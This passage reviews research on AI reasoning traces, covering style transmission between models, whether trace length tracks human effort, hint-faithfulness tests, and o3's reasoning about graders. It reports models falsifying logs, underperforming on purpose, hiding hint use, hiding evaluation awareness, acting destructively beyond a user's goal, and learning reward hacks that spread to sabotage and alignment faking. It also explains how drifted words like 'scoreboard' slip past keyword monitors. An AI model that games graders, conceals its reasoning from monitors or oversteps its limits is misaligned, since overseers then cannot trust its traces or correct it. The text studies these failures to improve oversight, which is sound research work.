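It is therefore consistent for Schoen to give more weight to illegible models than to legible ones. But legible models are still weak evidence against his view, and if treatment is very common, neither kind of observation is much evidence either way. The numbers also apply only if an illegible trace comes from the model itself, which was not true of Jose's R1 results.

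Training on a model's reasoning traces doesn't always make them more legible. OpenAI's safety training acted directly on the text of o3's traces, and by Schoen's account it made the repetition worse, which surprised both him and nostalgebraist. To predict the effect of such training, we need to know what the traces looked like and what the training rewarded.

Developers could settle much of this by publishing randomly chosen traces from each stage of training and stating whether any reward or filter depended on their text. Independent researchers could run a smaller test on Olmo 3, whose pretraining data are public, by repeating the same reinforcement learning from several sets of starting traces. It would support Schoen's view if the runs drifted in similar ways whatever their starting style, and nostalgebraist's if each run mostly kept the style it began with.

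### How style passes from one model to the next

Few reasoning models now start as R1-Zero did. Developers usually add a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, often called mid-training, in which the model learns from selected material that can include older models' traces. The new model picks up the style and methods in those traces. Reinforcement learning then changes the style somewhat, and the resulting traces may be used to train the next model.

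Of all the training methods in commercial use, this is the closest to cultural transmission. The learner can be a new base model that has never solved such problems, and it learns from text its predecessor wrote. A mannerism can be passed on this way even if it is no longer useful or never was. But as in the transmission chains, the new model's existing tendencies should pull odd wording back towards ordinary usage.

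A few cases of models being trained on other models' output are well documented. DeepSeek used edited traces from R1-Zero to start R1, then trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. Two of these smaller models had an average illegibility score of 3.3 in Jose's tests, which may mean they inherited illegible habits. But R1 itself scored only 2.28 on a working host, so a fault in hosting or grading may be a better explanation.

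Anthropic's models also bear on the dispute over defaults. According to nostalgebraist, the company has said that it stopped applying reinforcement learning directly to the text of Claude's traces with the Claude 4.5 models, but that it still began training the newer models by fine-tuning them on traces from older ones. Anthropic also disclosed that the grader had accidentally been shown traces in some share of training episodes for several recent models. A model can thus inherit the effects of pressure that its developers no longer intend to apply. To nostalgebraist, the case suggests that a good starting style can last through later training, while Schoen sees models that have never been free of pressure on their text.

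The origin of OpenAI's odd vocabulary is less certain. 1a3orn guesses that the company began the GPT-5 models' training with o3's traces to save time, which would explain why "marinade" appears in both. A shared base model or similar training on similar problems would also explain it. OpenAI has not confirmed any of these explanations. If the later models inherited the vocabulary from o3, then o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max count as one observation of drift, not three, as 1a3orn points out. Model families with legible traces may not be independent observations either, because several may have learned from one another's output.

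One objection to 1a3orn's guess is that OpenAI could have filtered out the strange traces first. How well that works depends on how common they are. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the traces that contain an odd usage and keeps the rest. If 30% of the original traces contain it, only about 4% of the filtered set will. If 99% contain it, about 91% of the filtered set still will, because there were hardly any clean traces to keep. Almost all of o3's published traces have some strange wording, so such a filter might not have helped much. Rewriting the traces, as DeepSeek did with some of R1-Zero's, would avoid the shortage of clean ones.

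The effect of filtering out the odd usage also doesn't last if later rewards favour it. In the earlier example of a phrase that slightly improves accuracy, each round multiplied its odds by 1.2. At that rate, a usage that filtering had cut from 30% to 4% would pass 30% again after 13 rounds. If the usage doesn't affect accuracy, rewards don't steadily increase it, and one careful filtering could last for several generations of models.

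Outsiders don't know which other models, if any, helped train most released models. Anthropic states that the training data for Mythos 5 included synthetic data generated by other models, which could mean reasoning traces, ordinary answers or rewritten documents. Without knowing which, nobody outside the company can tell whether Mythos 5's denser style came from its own reinforcement learning or from its training text.

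## Whether readable traces show humanlike thinking

A reader could not learn how o3 or Mythos 5 thinks from clearer wording alone. A trace can be easy to read but wrong about where an answer came from, and even an accurate trace can contain reasoning that no person would use. Researchers therefore look for other evidence, such as how much work each problem takes and what changes a model's answers.

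### Trace length and human effort

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of resemblance. The researchers gave people and reasoning models the same problems, timed the people and counted the tokens in the models' traces. The seven tasks were arithmetic written in digits, arithmetic written in words, syllogisms, consistency judgements, chains of comparisons, intuitive judgements about causes, and the ARC challenge, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

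*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces and human response times averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across tasks. *The cost of thinking* (MIT News) reports that arithmetic took the least work and ARC the most for both people and models.

The first figure, a correlation of 0.57, is substantial but accounts for only about a third of the variation. The second is based on only seven task averages, and many measures of work would put simple sums and grid puzzles at opposite ends.

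A model's effort can also resemble a person's even when their methods are very different. The earlier trace that subtracted 30 from 84 using remainders would get longer with larger numbers, because it would need more divisors. People also take longer with larger numbers, so the length of even this trace could increase with human effort.

De Varda told MIT News that the models' traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the real computation probably happens in an abstract form without language. He thinks the same is true of people. He therefore claims that models and people are alike in how much work a problem takes, not that the traces record the models' thinking. That likeness could hold even for a model whose traces nobody could read.

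### What trace length measures

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra tokens improve accuracy. They varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from no trace to a long one. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for two-digit sums as for one-digit sums, whereas people took longer over the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the models learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions, and reproduce that pattern.

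Hu and Wang are more favourable to the comparison. They tested two gpt-oss models at three effort settings and found positive correlations with human times in every task, from 0.24 to 0.91. The correlations hardly changed with the setting, but many traces also hardly changed in length, so this was a weak test of whether effort matters.

The arithmetic results are more informative. Harder versions of the same kind of sum, such as those with carrying or with three numbers instead of two, produced longer traces on average than easier versions in 47 of 48 comparisons. A fixed habit of writing at length would not produce this pattern, but a habit learned from examples with longer traces for harder problems might.

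If reinforcement learning produced the resemblance, models trained without it should show much less of it. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared four groups on six of the original tasks.

| Models | Average correlation with human times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model | 0.56 |
| Six standard Qwen and Llama models | 0.53 |
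| Six Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's traces | 0.34 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that humanlike effort emerges from reinforcement learning and that imitation destroys it. The claim about imitation has better support. R1 is the only model in the comparison that represents reinforcement learning, and V3's results are close to R1's. Human text, or the structure of the problems themselves, could account for most of the resemblance.

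The imitators' low score matters for the comparison with culture because they picked up R1's long-winded style from text, apparently without learning which problems needed the extra work. They used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the standard models.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) uses problems whose form gives no clue to their difficulty. Each of the 160 items describes the beginning and end of a short story, and the solver picks the better of two explanations for what happened in between. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The right explanation is that his phone rang during a performance.

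The study had 120 human participants. After Arthur controlled for problem length, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. The correlation was 0.33 for R1 and 0.20 for V3, a difference that could be due to chance.

People and models also tended to make mistakes on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on items that R1 answered correctly and 47.8% of the time on items it got wrong. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models were reasoning about the stories and had not memorised the answers. Some of the overlap could come from ambiguous items, because people and models would both often disagree with a doubtful answer key.

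### Giving up and carrying on

Humans and models can find the same problems hard but respond to the difficulty differently. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed the data on three of the tasks and compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' traces were longer when they failed. Results on the intuitive task went in the same direction, but those on the comparison task were mixed, partly because each model made only five to eight mistakes on it.

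Some people gave up on a puzzle after a few moves, while others worked on it at length and still failed. A person who is making no progress on a puzzle has other things to do. A reward based only on the outcome does not penalize extra tokens, so it gives a model no such reason to stop. The data cannot confirm this explanation because each model tried each puzzle only once. Wang therefore compared models that solved a puzzle with models that did not, and any of them might have behaved differently on a second try.

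In Wang's data, failed traces on the grid puzzles contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of similar length. DeepSeek had counted "wait" as a sign of growing reflection in R1-Zero, but here such words are also a sign that the model is stuck.

Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, analyzed the content of traces, rather than their length, using 28 elements from research on human cognition. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reports that the study covered more than 170,000 traces and found that models relied on simple default strategies when tasks got harder. This is evidence against a close resemblance to human thinking on hard problems, where a self-taught model has the most to discover.

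### Hints that change an answer

In the standard test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a planted hint. If the model switches to the hinted option, they check whether it mentions the hint in its trace. The earlier example of a model that copied its answer from a note reading "key: 54" is a small version of this test.

Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and a leaked answer. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long explanation is not necessarily complete.

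They also found that reinforcement learning with outcome rewards made traces somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models that learned to exploit hints to earn reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Rewarding answers can evidently change what a model relies on without the change appearing in its traces.

Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions. The share of influential hints they acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the acknowledgment rate better than size did. Across all models, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that appealed to an earlier answer.

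These percentages depend heavily on the classifier. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A gap of that size between two studies may therefore come from the classifiers rather than the models.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a second paper based on the same data, examines 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested. It searches the traces and final answers separately for words connected with the hint.

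| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A monitor that reads the trace therefore has much more information than one that reads only the answer. But the table probably makes the traces look more faithful than they are. Words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear in a trace that never states that a hint affected the answer, and a trace can mention a hint but give a different reason for the choice. Some models would also have picked the same wrong option without the hint.

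In another study that Young describes, R1 received hints on logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. An unreported helpful hint is particularly hard to catch, because the answer is right and the reasoning looks sound.

Poor self-reports do not make a model less humanlike, since people also give unreliable accounts of how they reached a decision. De Varda and colleagues make a similar point in reply to critics, arguing that traces need not be more transparent than people's reports of their own thinking. This supports the claim that traces resemble human thinking, but it also means that a humanlike trace can't be relied on to show what a model is doing.

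### Reasoning about graders in o3

The hint experiments test influences that researchers planted. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied a habit that developed during training. They examined successive versions of o3 from part of its reinforcement learning for capability, before any safety training.

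In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario. Suppose a model plays an employee who records safety measurements. It is metagaming if it reasons about whether another language model will score its reply, but not if it reasons about whether the boss will check the log, because the boss is part of the scenario.

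They concentrated on five tests:

- Survey: the model privately answers questions about upgrades to its powers, and must then send a copy to a review board that rejects power-seeking answers. It can change the copy.
- Measurements: the model has a goal to pursue and records values above a required limit. It can falsify the log.
- Programming: the task is impossible, and the model can claim to have finished it.
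- Underperformance: the model learns that a high score will stop its developers from deploying it. It can fail on purpose.
- Prisoner's dilemma: the model plays a repeated game in which it can cooperate or deceive.

Over this stretch of training, o3 became more likely to write during alignment tests that it might be in one. It did so in 2% of these tests at the start and 20.6% at the end, although it had not trained on tests of this kind. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability, so o3 had not simply begun to call every test an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

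In the measurements test, metagaming became more common while the traces stayed about the same length, so longer traces do not explain the increase. Incentives did make a difference in the underperformance test, where awareness of being tested grew when a high score would block deployment, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block it.

In the survey test, one trace includes the blunt line "But we only care about grade for this conversation." In another test, o3 speculated that the scoring might look for certain keywords. The model's behavior also changed, as it increasingly searched its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there.

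Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign that o3 had adopted a villainous character, as some models do after training on harmful examples. Successful reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the verifier, also remained very rare in training. In the survey test, the rate of misaligned actions rose and fell with no significant net change.

That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the rate was high throughout. In many of the other alignment tests, the rate either rose or stayed high. The researchers also could not tell from the traces why o3 had taken the misaligned actions.

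The effects of later safety training varied widely between tests. In the measurements test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the programming test, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the underperformance test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, monitoring and manual review confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of replies.

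The detailed analysis covers one model from one company, but OpenAI reports similar increases in more recent training runs. The comparison follows the same model through training, so it is better evidence about reinforcement learning than a comparison of two finished models. It does not show which training tasks caused the increases.

### Shifted meanings and gibberish

During the same training, o3 came to use "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever might be checking its work outside the story. The words were rare at first but became more common, and more often had this new meaning, as training went on. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find them.

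A reader notices at once that a string of "illusions" and "overshadow" is odd. But "the scoreboard may not count this move" is good English and makes sense in a game with the ordinary meaning of "scoreboard", so the reader may not realise that the word refers to the system grading the model. Detecting the change in meaning requires many traces from different stages of training and working out what the word refers to in each.

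Automatic checks do no better. A language-consistency reward would miss both "scoreboard" and "marinade", and perplexity stays low because each word fits its sentence.

A shift in wording can also make a measurement misleading. Suppose a model reasons about graders in 20% of its traces, and a monitor searches for "grader" and "test". If half of those traces switch to "scoreboard", the monitor will flag only 10%, and the developers may think the model is reasoning about graders less often. A mild drift in ordinary words can therefore be worse for oversight than nonsense, which attracts more attention.

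### Awareness missing from the trace

The steep fall in the measurements test may have happened because safety training gave o3 better reasons for recording the true values, or because it taught the model to stop writing about graders while still taking them into account. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 shows that the second possibility is realistic. It states that the model's rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded are "significant, and not always verbalized" (Anthropic, 2026), so counting instances of either from the trace alone gives too low a number.

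The card also describes cases in which Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. Interpretability analyses, which study a model's internal activity instead of its text, indicated that the model was aware at the time that it was overstepping. When asked about itself, Mythos 5 repeatedly urged Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states, which is sound advice at least for questions about grading.

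Internal activity associated with tests may only mean that the prompt resembles a test, and it may not affect what the model does. To show that this apparent awareness matters, researchers have to suppress the activity and see whether the model behaves differently.

### How learned cheating spreads

Another Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), examined what happens when a model does learn to cheat. The researchers gave a model information about reward hacks and then trained it on real programming tasks with tests vulnerable to those hacks. The model learned to use them, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in other settings, for example by pretending to be aligned and trying to sabotage code.

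When the training prompts described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. One explanation is that human writing links cheating with other kinds of dishonesty, so a model trained to take forbidden shortcuts also becomes more like a cheat in other ways. If that is right, the wider misbehaviour came partly from starting with human writing, which Pope found reassuring.

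Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same tests on o3 and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. The two results do not conflict, because o3 seldom succeeded at reward hacking in the training they studied and so had little successful cheating to generalise from. Together, they show that a model can reason a great deal about its graders without becoming broadly misaligned.

### Attention to examiners as a human trait

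Someone who expects self-taught models to stay humanlike could accept all this evidence about graders and see nothing alien in it. Students study past papers to learn what examiners like, and employees work harder when a manager walks by. Human writing often describes such behaviour, and o3's attention to who might be watching is easy to recognise. It also responds to incentives like a person with something to gain.

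This fairly answers anyone who treats metagaming as proof of an inhuman mind, but it is weaker evidence that the model thinks like a person. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe metagaming as broadly useful for earning reward, so training could favour it in almost any system capable of it. For the same reason, AlphaZero's success at learning through practice was poor evidence that it learned like a human.

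The motives that compete with this habit may also differ between people and models. A medical student who studies only for the exam will later face patients, colleagues and perhaps a guilty conscience. An outcome reward includes nothing comparable, and o3's traces do not show whether anything besides the grade restrained the model.

Even if readable traces perfectly resembled human thinking, relying on them would not be safe, because some people behave well only when they are observed. Institutions deal with this through surprise inspections and by following people's work over many years, without relying on the reasons people give. A readable trace is useful only as one piece of evidence to compare with what the model does when it has no sign that anyone is checking.
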